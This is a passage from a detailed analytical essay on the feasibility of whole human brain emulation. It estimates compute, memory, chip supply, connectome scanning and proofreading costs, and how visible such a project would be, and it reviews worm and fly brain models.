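For the levels of detail that matter most, the 2008 roadmap's estimates run from 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a spiking network to 10<sup>26</sup> for the proteome. The lower figure is easy to reproduce. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and simulators typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain activity. One operation per synapse per step gives

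$$10^{14} \times 10^{4} = 10^{18}$$

The neurons themselves add little computation. The simplest spiking model, leaky integrate-and-fire, sums a cell's inputs, lets the total decay over time, and fires when it crosses a threshold. Each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion need at most about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues finished that September, revisits these requirements for current hardware. The five authors set out to update the 17-year-old roadmap. The Fieldcrest Foundation funded them, and several dozen specialists helped. They review how well researchers can record brain activity, map brain structure and run brain models for five species: the roundworm, the zebrafish larva, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They leave out ethics and most detail about proteins and gene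 activity. One author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in the emulation company Eon Systems.

Their hardware chapter covers two models. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels and lets synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They find that a worm or fly brain would fit on a single modern graphics chip and a mouse brain would need a small cluster. A human brain would need a very large cluster, though no larger than xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical speed of about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

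That is a hundredth of the roadmap's 10<sup>22</sup> for electrophysiology, but the model has only five compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that very detailed models might need hundreds, which would raise the requirement in proportion. Neither of their models includes lasting changes in synapses, so an emulation based on either couldn't form new memories.

Better software could reduce the arithmetic. Neurons in a standard model of the cortex fire about three times a second, so each synapse has only about three signals to pass on per second, and updating it 10,000 times a second is mostly wasted work. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computation by at least a couple of orders of magnitude, although the savings shrink if many neurons fire at high rates, because keeping track of the signals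 also takes computation.

### Why Carlsmith's number is lower

People who discuss brains and computers often quote a much smaller figure from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup>, but this doesn't show that it could run a person, because Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, not to emulate it.

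But Carlsmith was asking how fast a computer must be to do what a brain can do, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to write. That software could work completely differently from a brain. One of his methods takes the computing power used by programs that do the retina's job and scales it up to the whole brain. Such a program only has to turn images into the right signals, and it can ignore how the retina's cells do it. An emulation can't ignore how the brain's cells work, because a person's memories and habits depend on the strengths of particular synapses.

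Another of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses and gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. An event-driven model with simple neurons might need a similar amount. But the two figures measure different things, because Carlsmith could leave out any feature of the brain that clever software can replace, whereas an emulator has to keep every feature that makes a particular brain behave as it does.

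### Memory and data transfer

Reading memory usually limits brain simulations more than arithmetic does. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, but a simple synapse needs only about one operation for every few bytes. A program that reads four bytes for every synapse at every step would have to read 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes per second to simulate a human brain. That would take more than a million H100s, although a thousand could do the arithmetic. Event-driven programs avoid most of this reading, but the data they do need is scattered around the memory, and chips are slow at collecting scattered data.

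Processing speed is still improving faster than memory and the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is 42,400 times faster than the Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

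In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a human-scale simulation of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to decide how many connections each region should have with the others but generated the individual connections at random, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's brain. They also kept the synapses fixed, because they thought biologists knew too little to set learning rules for a whole brain.

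The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical maximum. The model needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.7 petabytes between them (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Feng and colleagues also developed a way to save memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever the program needs them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. But regeneration works only if a formula produced the connections and they never change. An emulation would have to store the connections a scan found and change them as the person learned.

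They don't say how much slower than real time the simulation ran. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an older run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed large simulation so far ran in 2025 on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments, and the program, Neulite, calculates the ion flows and voltage changes in each compartment. This is roughly the roadmap's electrophysiology level.

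Researchers at the institute and at Japan's University of Electro-Communications (UEC, 2025) used 145,728 of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 nodes. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the computer took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model covered only the cortex, which contains about a seventh of a mouse's 70 million neurons. The researchers built it from data on many animals, so it did not emulate one particular mouse, just as CerebroSim did not emulate one particular person.

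Still, it gives an independent check on the roadmap. A human brain has about 3,800 times as many synapses as this model, and simulating one at full speed would multiply the computing needed by another 32, to about 120,000 Fugakus. Fugaku can do more than 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the total is about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, five times the roadmap's estimate for this level.

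Most of that capacity would sit idle while processors waited for data. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated speed of 7.3 quadrillion operations per second for the mouse simulation, less than 2% of Fugaku's peak. If software could keep the processors busy, the same extrapolation would give a requirement of only about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. That is midway between the roadmap's figure and the Colossus-sized one from 2025, which suggests that neither is wildly wrong for models of this kind.

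### How many emulations the world's chips could run

Epoch AI measures the supply of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, about 42 million would be running by the end of 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that some 60 large sites account for 12 million, or about 27% of the total. That implies a total of about 44 million, though some of those sites were still under construction.

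With 40 million H100-equivalents at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, the total is 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Dividing it by each requirement gives:

| Level of detail | Operations per second | H100-equivalents per emulation | Emulations the total could run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Five compartments per neuron | about 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000 | 400 |
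| Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | 4 |
| Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion | 0.004 |
| Proteome | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100 billion | 0.0004 |

The table assumes that every chip runs at peak speed all the time. If emulations reached only 1% of peak speed, as CerebroSim did, the 40,000 emulations would become 400, and the four at the electrophysiology level would become one running at 4% of human speed.

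Calculating from memory capacity gives a similar result for the first row. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so CerebroSim's 2.7 petabytes would fill about 33,000 H100s. The world's chips could hold about 1,200 such brains. Event-driven software wouldn't raise this limit, because a synapse takes up memory whether or not it is active.

A whole emulation probably also has to run at one site, since sending signals between distant sites adds delays. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* puts the largest site in June 2025 at 300,000 H100-equivalents, with the record doubling every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have about 1.7 million by December 2026. That would be more than enough for the five-compartment model, but an electrophysiological emulation would run at a sixth of human speed, even at peak efficiency.

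If total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be enough for one metabolome emulation by about 2032 and one proteome emulation by about 2035. But that rate is tenfold every 2.4 years, about twice as fast as computing power per dollar has usually improved. The difference comes from buyers spending more each year, which can't continue indefinitely. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips rose about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

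So if simple neurons are enough, computing power already looks sufficient for anyone who can afford a very large cluster. But the software isn't ready. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) notes that nobody had reported a simulator for simple spiking neurons on graphics chips that could both use a whole cluster and meet neuroscientists' standards of accuracy.

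### More copies or faster ones

Experiments with small pieces of cortex suggest that Hanson's exchange of copies for speed breaks down early.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. Four Graphcore chips, which keep data in small memories beside each processor core, ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. The best result on a single graphics card is about 3.7 times faster than real time.

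Doubling the number of chips to eight slowed the simulation from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. Each chip had fewer neurons to update, but that was already the smallest part of the work, and the chips had to exchange signals with more partners. Eight chips could do almost three times as much by running two separate copies of the simulation on four chips each.

The delay comes from the way these simulations keep time. In each cycle, the cores update their neurons, collect the resulting spikes, send them to the other cores and deliver them to the right synapses. No core can go on to the next cycle until the spikes have arrived. The length of a cycle in simulated time is the shortest delay with which one neuron affects another, because within that period the cores don't need to hear from each other. If the shortest delay between neurons on different machines is *d*, and the machines take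 time *L* to exchange a message, the speed-up over real time can't exceed

$$S_{\max} = \frac{d}{L}$$

A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to travel one hop between nodes. If *d* is 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation there could run at most 93 times faster than a person, even if the calculations took no time. If *d* is 1 millisecond, the limit is about 930 times.

Signals between distant brain regions take longer than signals between neighbours, so developers could raise the limit by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same machine. CerebroSim already uses the longer delays to send messages while the processors do other work. Even so, when Feng and colleagues doubled the number of nodes simulating half a brain from 9,216 to 18,432, the simulation ran only about 1.5 times faster, because the calculations now finished before the communication did.

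Very fast emulations might also need different chips from those the AI industry mostly buys. At four Graphcore chips per 300 million synapses, a human brain would need 1.3 million chips, even if the extra links between them added no overhead. Emulations that run a hundred times faster than people may still be possible, and Schöfmann and colleagues write that modellers hope to reach that speed for small circuits. But an overhang in ordinary AI chips would make it much easier to run many copies than to run one very fast mind. That weakens arguments that a lead of a day or a week would become years of thinking time, though a leader could still put thousands of copies to work.

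### Chips that already have work

The overhang argument also assumes that existing computers would be available to run emulations. In 2026, most of the suitable ones are used for AI. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Running an emulation on a chip would therefore have to earn more than running an AI model on it, unless the emulation's owner was willing to lose money.

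Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A brain like CerebroSim's, which fills 33,000 of them, would cost $66,000 an hour, in line with the forum estimate of tens of thousands of dollars. To compete with a worker who costs $100 an hour, it would have to fit on 50 chips. Those have 4 terabytes of memory, about a third of a bit per synapse. Even one byte per synapse would take 1,250 chips and cost $2,500 an hour. Developers could use cheaper, slower memory, but the emulation would run more slowly.

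Running emulations on idle chips would still cost money for electricity. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each signal delivered to a synapse. At the firing rate in their model, 100 trillion synapses would use about 4 megawatts, or roughly $400 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their energy use per signal is among the lowest reported, and it excludes the power used by the rest of the computer system.

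If emulations ran on chips rented at these prices, there would be few of them at the start. One per cent of the world's AI chips, or 400,000, would be enough for 12 brains of CerebroSim's size, or four if each neuron had five compartments. The population could then grow as prices fell and developers found details they could leave out, but this would take years. Sandberg's overshoot is based on a fixed price of computing, but buying enough chips to run millions of emulations at once would drive the price up, and there wouldn't be enough chips to buy.

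Owners could choose differently for reasons other than profit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wanted emulated scientists would therefore have only a few firms to pressure. In 2008, Shulman described a similar scenario, in which a state takes over server farms. An AI company could also divert its own machines, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough for at most 40 emulations with five compartments per neuron.

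Competition from AI could also make the eventual overhang larger. AI companies are paying for chips and data centres that nobody would have built for neuroscience. If demand for AI fell sharply after a working emulation existed, or shortly before, owners would have millions of spare chips, and only electricity and upkeep would limit how many copies of it they ran.

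## Brain scanning from 2008 to 2026

The world's AI chips could hold a simple model of a human brain, but nobody has a human wiring map. The largest complete map by neuron count is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and that it took a decade of collaboration to make. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

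### How researchers map a brain

Every complete connectome so far has come from electron microscopy. Technicians fix the tissue, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The Allen Institute cut and imaged roughly 28,000 slices from one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to Princeton University (2025). Lost or damaged slices are a serious problem because they make it hard to match the fibres on either side of the gap.

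Google's flood-filling network, a program that traces cells from slice to slice, starts at a single pixel and spreads to all the others that belong to the same object. Tracing programs make two kinds of mistakes. They can split one neuron into pieces, which loses connections, or merge two neurons, which adds false connections. Human proofreaders look for and correct both.

Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Light microscopes can't separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, so technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water. If the tissue grows to 20 times its original width, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in expanded tissue, including receptors that look identical in an electron microscope's grey images.

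### What they have mapped

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, the roundworm was the only animal with a complete connectome. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, from a female, followed in 2024. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, 54.5 million connections. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the map.

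*Probe-EM* (2026) puts proofreading one fly brain at tens of person-years. That fits Asimov Press's figure of 20 to 30 minutes per neuron, which comes to 23 to 35 working years for the whole brain.

A fly's brain takes up less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Researchers have imaged larger pieces of mammal brain but have corrected only a little of what they imaged. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. More than 150 scientists worked on the project, which The New York Times (2025) calls a $100 million effort that began in 2016. The money paid for recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse as well as for mapping the wiring.

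Proofreaders have comprehensively traced only about 1,500 of the mouse neurons. This took over a million manual fixes, or roughly 700 per neuron, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025). Proofreading is similarly incomplete for a scan of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that another team published in 2024. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they reviewed in that scan.

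The next step is to map volumes ten times larger. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), a grant to a Harvard-led group, funds a map of 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, a region that encodes memories. The images may exceed tens of petabytes. The Allen Institute has a grant to map another 10 cubic millimetres. Google, a partner in the Harvard project, says the American government's whole programme has a budget of $150 million for 11 projects. According to Asimov Press, the programme aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to map a complete one by 2033.

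Some of the field's money is going to smaller projects. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes Bock's plan to offer electron microscopy to biologists who lack access to it, and to run many small comparative projects instead of attempting another record-breaking brain scan. This should spread the skills and machines more widely, but it won't produce a scan of a whole mammal brain.

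### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain to map its connectome would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation working on cheaper methods, notes that proofreading would therefore take more than 95% of the budget.

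A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If everything rises in proportion to volume, the requirements are:

| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 500 mm<sup>3</sup> | 1.2 million mm<sup>3</sup> |
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images | 500 petabytes | 1.2 million petabytes |
| Electron microscope time | 100 machine-years | 240,000 machine-years |
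| Cost of imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |

At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a human brain would take

$$3.5 \times 86 \times 10^{9} \approx 300 \text{ billion hours}$$

or the working time of 150 million people for a year. The true figure for 2024 methods was probably higher. Many neurons in a one-millimetre sample run off its edges, so proofreaders correct only part of each one. Asimov Press says that a full mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If human neurons took that long too, the total would be over three trillion hours.

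If costs keep falling at their past rate, this problem will last for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, halving about every five years. But proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each rodent neuron, and mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require the total cost to fall to one cent per neuron. At the historical pace, getting from $1,000 to one cent would take nearly 90 years.

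### PATHFINDER

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, improved considerably on that pace. Like earlier programs, it divides the images into fragments of neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores the plausibility of the shape that each possible join would produce. The program rejects joins with low scores, such as those that would give a neuron an impossible bend or branching pattern.

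In a test on axons (long output fibres) in a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. Its developers calculated that this could let people proofread up to 84 times faster, or about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $150 million, less than Wellcome's estimate for imaging.

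Proofreading a human brain would still take 18 billion hours and cost about $360 billion at the same wage. To bring that below a billion dollars, the software would have to become several hundred times better again. The calculation also assumes that human tissue is as easy to trace as that mouse sample. Human brains often go longer without oxygen before anyone can preserve them, and the resulting membrane damage would cause more errors.

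Software has kept improving since then. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to PATHFINDER's training data made it faster and more accurate. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learned from proofreaders' past work and added joins directly to an invertebrate reconstruction. *Probe-EM*'s method needs no training examples and cut manual time by a third in tests.

The most promising result for full automation comes from *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), which collected more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A model trained on them makes such decisions as accurately as a human expert. But correcting a neuron takes many decisions. If a mouse neuron needs 700 fixes, a program that is right 99% of the time leaves about seven mistakes in it, and one wrong merge can join two large cells. Nobody knows how many such mistakes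 an emulation could tolerate.

### E11 Bio's barcodes

E11 Bio tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses 18 proteins that fill a cell and that antibodies can distinguish. Researchers put the gene for each protein into a harmless virus and inject a mixture of these viruses into a living mouse's brain. Different viruses infect different neurons at random, so each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. After the mouse dies, the researchers expand the brain tissue and photograph it through several rounds of antibody staining. Software can then follow a neuron by its barcode as well as its shape.

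Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations, but the pilot study achieved far less variety than that. Each protein appeared in about 20% of cells. If the proteins appeared independently, the chance that two neurons had the same barcode would be

$$(0.2^2 + 0.8^2)^{18} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

In the sample, 80% of cells had a barcode that no other cell shared. Doubling the number of proteins would cut the chance of a match to about one in a million. A human brain would still contain a huge number of duplicates, but the software only has to distinguish neurons that are close to each other.

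Payne and colleagues found that barcodes let their software trace labelled neurons eight times further before making an error. The software could also reconnect neurons across gaps, which PATHFINDER's shape scoring doesn't directly address. Gaps would matter a great deal in a human brain, because nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three directions. But the pilot covered only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and the eightfold gain applies only to neurons that carried barcodes. Payne and colleagues see a path to connectomes at a hundredth of the cost, but they have not demonstrated it.

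For human emulation, the viruses are a bigger problem than the number of proteins. They would have to reach almost every neuron while the person was alive, and the neurons would then need time to make the proteins. A team would therefore need a living volunteer rather than an already preserved brain, and probably approval for a treatment with no medical benefit.

### If AI does all the proofreading

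The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that advanced AI will make tracing and proofreading essentially free. It argues that physical work would then limit the speed of the process. Someone would still have to cut, expand, stain and image 1.2 million blocks of tissue, and greater intelligence wouldn't shorten the time a gel takes to set. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, makes a similar point in Asimov Press about how much AI could speed up the whole process.

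The memo's cost estimates for scanning a human brain range from $4 billion with expansion microscopy to $100 billion with electron microscopy. Expansion microscopy would need 16,000 microscopes for a year and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process tissue. Finishing in three months would take four times as many microscopes and people. The chemical steps take several weeks regardless of spending.

The $100 billion figure is probably too low, since scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget gives at least $480 billion. The figure rests on the statement that 20 electron microscopes took four years to scan a mouse brain, which never happened. The memo seems to have reported a projection like Wellcome's as a past event. The timing is reasonable, since the fastest microscopes, at 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, would also need about 80 machine-years for a mouse brain. But the memo's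 price for one microscope ranges from $500,000 to $10 million, which alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of 20. Schons also arrives at about $100 billion, but he multiplies the cost for a mouse brain by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, although imaging costs depend on volume.

The $4 billion price depends on a machine that doesn't exist yet. The best expansion method for tracing every neuron took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, imaging a human brain in a year would take 900,000 microscopes. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times faster, but not yet at the necessary resolution. The memo's estimate of 16,000 microscopes depends on engineers combining that speed with the expansion method. This seems plausible, since the fast microscopes and the tissue preparation both work separately, but nobody has demonstrated the combination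 on a large sample.

Staining could raise the cost again, because PRISM needed seven rounds of staining and imaging to read its barcodes and five other proteins. Seven rounds at full resolution would increase imaging time from 16,000 machine-years to 112,000 and the cost from $4 billion to $28 billion. Barcodes might offset some of this by allowing lower-resolution images. Still, AI that could trace neurons without barcodes would save a lot of microscope time as well as proofreading.

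One mistake in the memo makes the job look harder than it is. An appendix, mostly written by an AI model, says that a one-millimetre block would expand to 16 centimetres across and fill four litres. Expanded 16-fold, the block would be 16 millimetres across and fill about four millilitres. The blocks in preparation at any moment would therefore fill a large bucket instead of many rooms, and a whole expanded brain would occupy about five cubic metres.

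Storage is expensive but manageable. The raw images would take up about a zettabyte, or a million petabytes. If software could compress them a hundredfold, a year of cloud storage would cost $2.4 billion at the memo's prices, while buying the equipment might cost $100–500 million. Without compression, the cloud bill would be $240 billion, so the team would have to trace neurons as the images arrived and discard most of the originals.

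The memo also estimates how quickly this could happen if artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human mental work) arrived tomorrow. Researchers would first have to learn how neurons change over time, then test the whole process on a mouse, and then scan a person. The author thinks this would take six months if everything worked the first time and funding were unlimited, but more realistically over a year.

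Six months looks too short. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types a year, so making 16,000 would take decades at today's rate. A project could finish quickly only if it ordered all 16,000 before the mouse tests showed what the microscopes had to record. Otherwise it would also have to wait for them to be built.

### Would anyone notice?

In the scan-last case, anyone who learns that a team is building enough microscopes for a human brain can estimate when the first emulation will run. How easy such a project would be to see depends mainly on the imaging method:

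| Imaging method | Machines to finish in one year | Machines to finish in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscopy | about 200,000 | about 40,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at demonstrated speed | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with the faster optics | 16,000 | 3,200 |
| A method 100 times faster again | 160 | 32 |

Nobody could secretly build 200,000 electron microscopes. Building 16,000 light microscopes would also be hard to hide at first, because they would need far more scientific cameras and lasers than the whole field buys now. But by the memo's estimate, making the microscopes and processing the tissue would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at peak, about as many as one large factory employs. Governments have kept bigger projects secret. A company would find it harder, since it would have to explain several billion dollars of spending to investors.

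A slower project would be easier to hide. A team that took five years would need only 3,200 microscopes, and could spread them over several sites that looked like ordinary neuroscience labs. If mouse connectomes become routine, as E11 Bio hopes, thousands of suitable microscopes may already be in use, and a large order will no longer be a clear sign that someone intends to scan a person.

The light microscopes in the last row of the table would remove most of the warning that emulation was coming. At present prices, 160 of them would cost between $28 million and $40 million, and they would fit in one university building. The largest job would then be preparing the tissue. At the memo's estimate of 1.5 hours of hands-on work per block, this would take about 900 person-years, unless robots did it or the team learned to process bigger blocks. A small group would therefore need both cheap microscopes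 and a much less laborious way to prepare tissue before it could surprise everyone.

Mouse scans should give some warning of human emulation, whatever the scanning method. A mouse brain would need only about seven machine-years with the faster optics, so a modest laboratory could finish one. If scanning is the last obstacle to fall, the resulting model would then run. To emulate a human brain, the laboratory would then mainly need money, machines and human tissue good enough to scan. This might take many years with today's manufacturing capacity, but a government that had already built the factories could be ready in one or two.

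### The second brain

Microscopes that have scanned one brain can start straight away on another, which technicians can prepare during the first scan. A fleet of 16,000 would then complete one brain a year, and since such microscopes last three to five years, it could scan three to five people before wearing out. The $4 billion spent on microscopes would come to about $1 billion per person, plus staff and storage. Schons expects a smaller saving with his more expensive project, from about $100 billion for the first human brain to tens of billions for each one after it.

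Slow scanning makes Hanson's worry about the first few templates more realistic. A single fleet of constant size would take a century to scan a hundred people. If its owners doubled its capacity every year, they would scan the hundredth person in the seventh year. During the first of those years, anyone with spare computers could be running copies of the first person and would have nobody else to copy. Slow adoption might still leave jobs for people scanned later.

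A rival that began only after seeing the first emulation would have to build a fleet of microscopes and then spend months scanning. That could easily take longer than the one-year lead Hanson expected in 2008. The lead would be shorter if the first team's preparations were visible, because rivals could order microscopes while that team was still waiting for its own. The first team might also sell scanning time, which would give customers their own templates but let the team decide who got one.

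## Turning scans into working models from 2008 to 2026

Wiring maps of small animals let researchers test the modelling step without waiting for a human scan. So far, success hasn't depended on the size of the brain. Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986 and still have no accepted emulation of its 300 or so neurons. The fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons, but in 2024, the year its wiring map came out, a model of it correctly predicted the results of many experiments.

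### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome leaves out the strength of each synapse, how easily each cell fires, how quickly a cell adds up its inputs, and how fast its connections change with experience. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers usually choose these values themselves, often by adjusting them until the model works. But very different values can make a circuit behave the same way, so a model that works may still have the wrong ones.

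Asimov Press estimates that a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters, so a model of a fly's brain would have at least 14 million. Modellers reduce the total by giving all cells of the same type the same parameter values.

Neurons also influence each other without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on distant cells with a matching receptor. Researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs in the roundworm, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

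Some of the missing processes are slow. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes neurons that help an animal avoid a food that made it sick. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in these cells, which begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One lasts until about three hours after the meal and the other until about eight. A laboratory that tested the cells for a few seconds at a time would miss both changes.

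Learning rules are the hardest part to measure. A synapse can change within a fraction of a second, over hours, or over weeks as neurons grow and remove connections. Imaging synapses in enough detail to map a connectome destroys the tissue, so researchers can't scan a brain, let it learn and scan it again.

### Recording activity or inferring it from structure

One remedy is to record a living brain and adjust the model until it reproduces the recording. If $a_t$ is the recorded activity at time $t$ and $\hat{a}_t(\theta)$ is the model's prediction with settings $\theta$, the modeller looks for the settings that give the smallest total error:

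$$\min_{\theta}\sum_t \left|\hat{a}_t(\theta)-a_t\right|$$

No recording yet covers 90% of any animal's neurons one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe these among the largest:

| Animal | Neurons | Neurons recorded together | Samples per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 300 | about 150 | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | over 70,000 | about 1 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | those in the top third of the brain | 8–12 |
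| Mouse | 70 million | up to 1 million | 2 |

Many neurons fire far more often than once or twice a second, so these recordings blur separate signals together. Sampling every neuron in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times more than the mouse recording in the table. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and at that pace closing the gap would take another 33 years. But faster microscopes wouldn't be enough, because microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface.

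The other remedy is to predict how a cell behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned in smaller animals. Asimov Press calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. It requires data on both structure and activity from the same animal, which are rare. Researchers have such data for the partly proofread cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary release covering the whole brain of one zebrafish larva.

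### Why the worm remains unsolved

The 1986 worm map combined pieces of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps cover individual worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Modellers who combine one worm's wiring with other worms' activity may therefore be using data that don't match.

The wiring is also a poor guide to how signals travel. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers tested 23,433 pairs of neurons by using light to activate individual neurons and watching how others responded. Signals often took routes that the anatomy didn't predict, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses.

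OpenWorm, which began in 2011, had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and borrowed the rest from other species. Its simulated neurons moved the body, but as of 2018 they received no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added this feedback and produced a simulated worm that zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. Its developers checked five of its 136 neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by their function. An optimisation program set the synapses' properties, which didn't have to match what biologists know about each cell's neurotransmitter.

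Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The team estimated from how quickly errors fell with more data that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The field also has no agreed test of success. People on AI forums have suggested training two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scanning worms from both. Faithful emulations should show the same difference in behaviour. No existing worm model could pass this test, because none is built from connection strengths measured in an individual worm.

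These failures are weaker evidence against brain emulation than they seem. A crawling worm bends so much that its neurons are difficult to track, and most of them use graded signals instead of the spikes common in mammals. Nobody has funded a project large enough to collect the missing measurements. In 2023 researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

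### What fly models got right

The fly model of 2024 came from a team led by Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report. It used simple spiking neurons and set the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* by a single rule:

$$w_{ij} = s_i\, n_{ij}\, W$$

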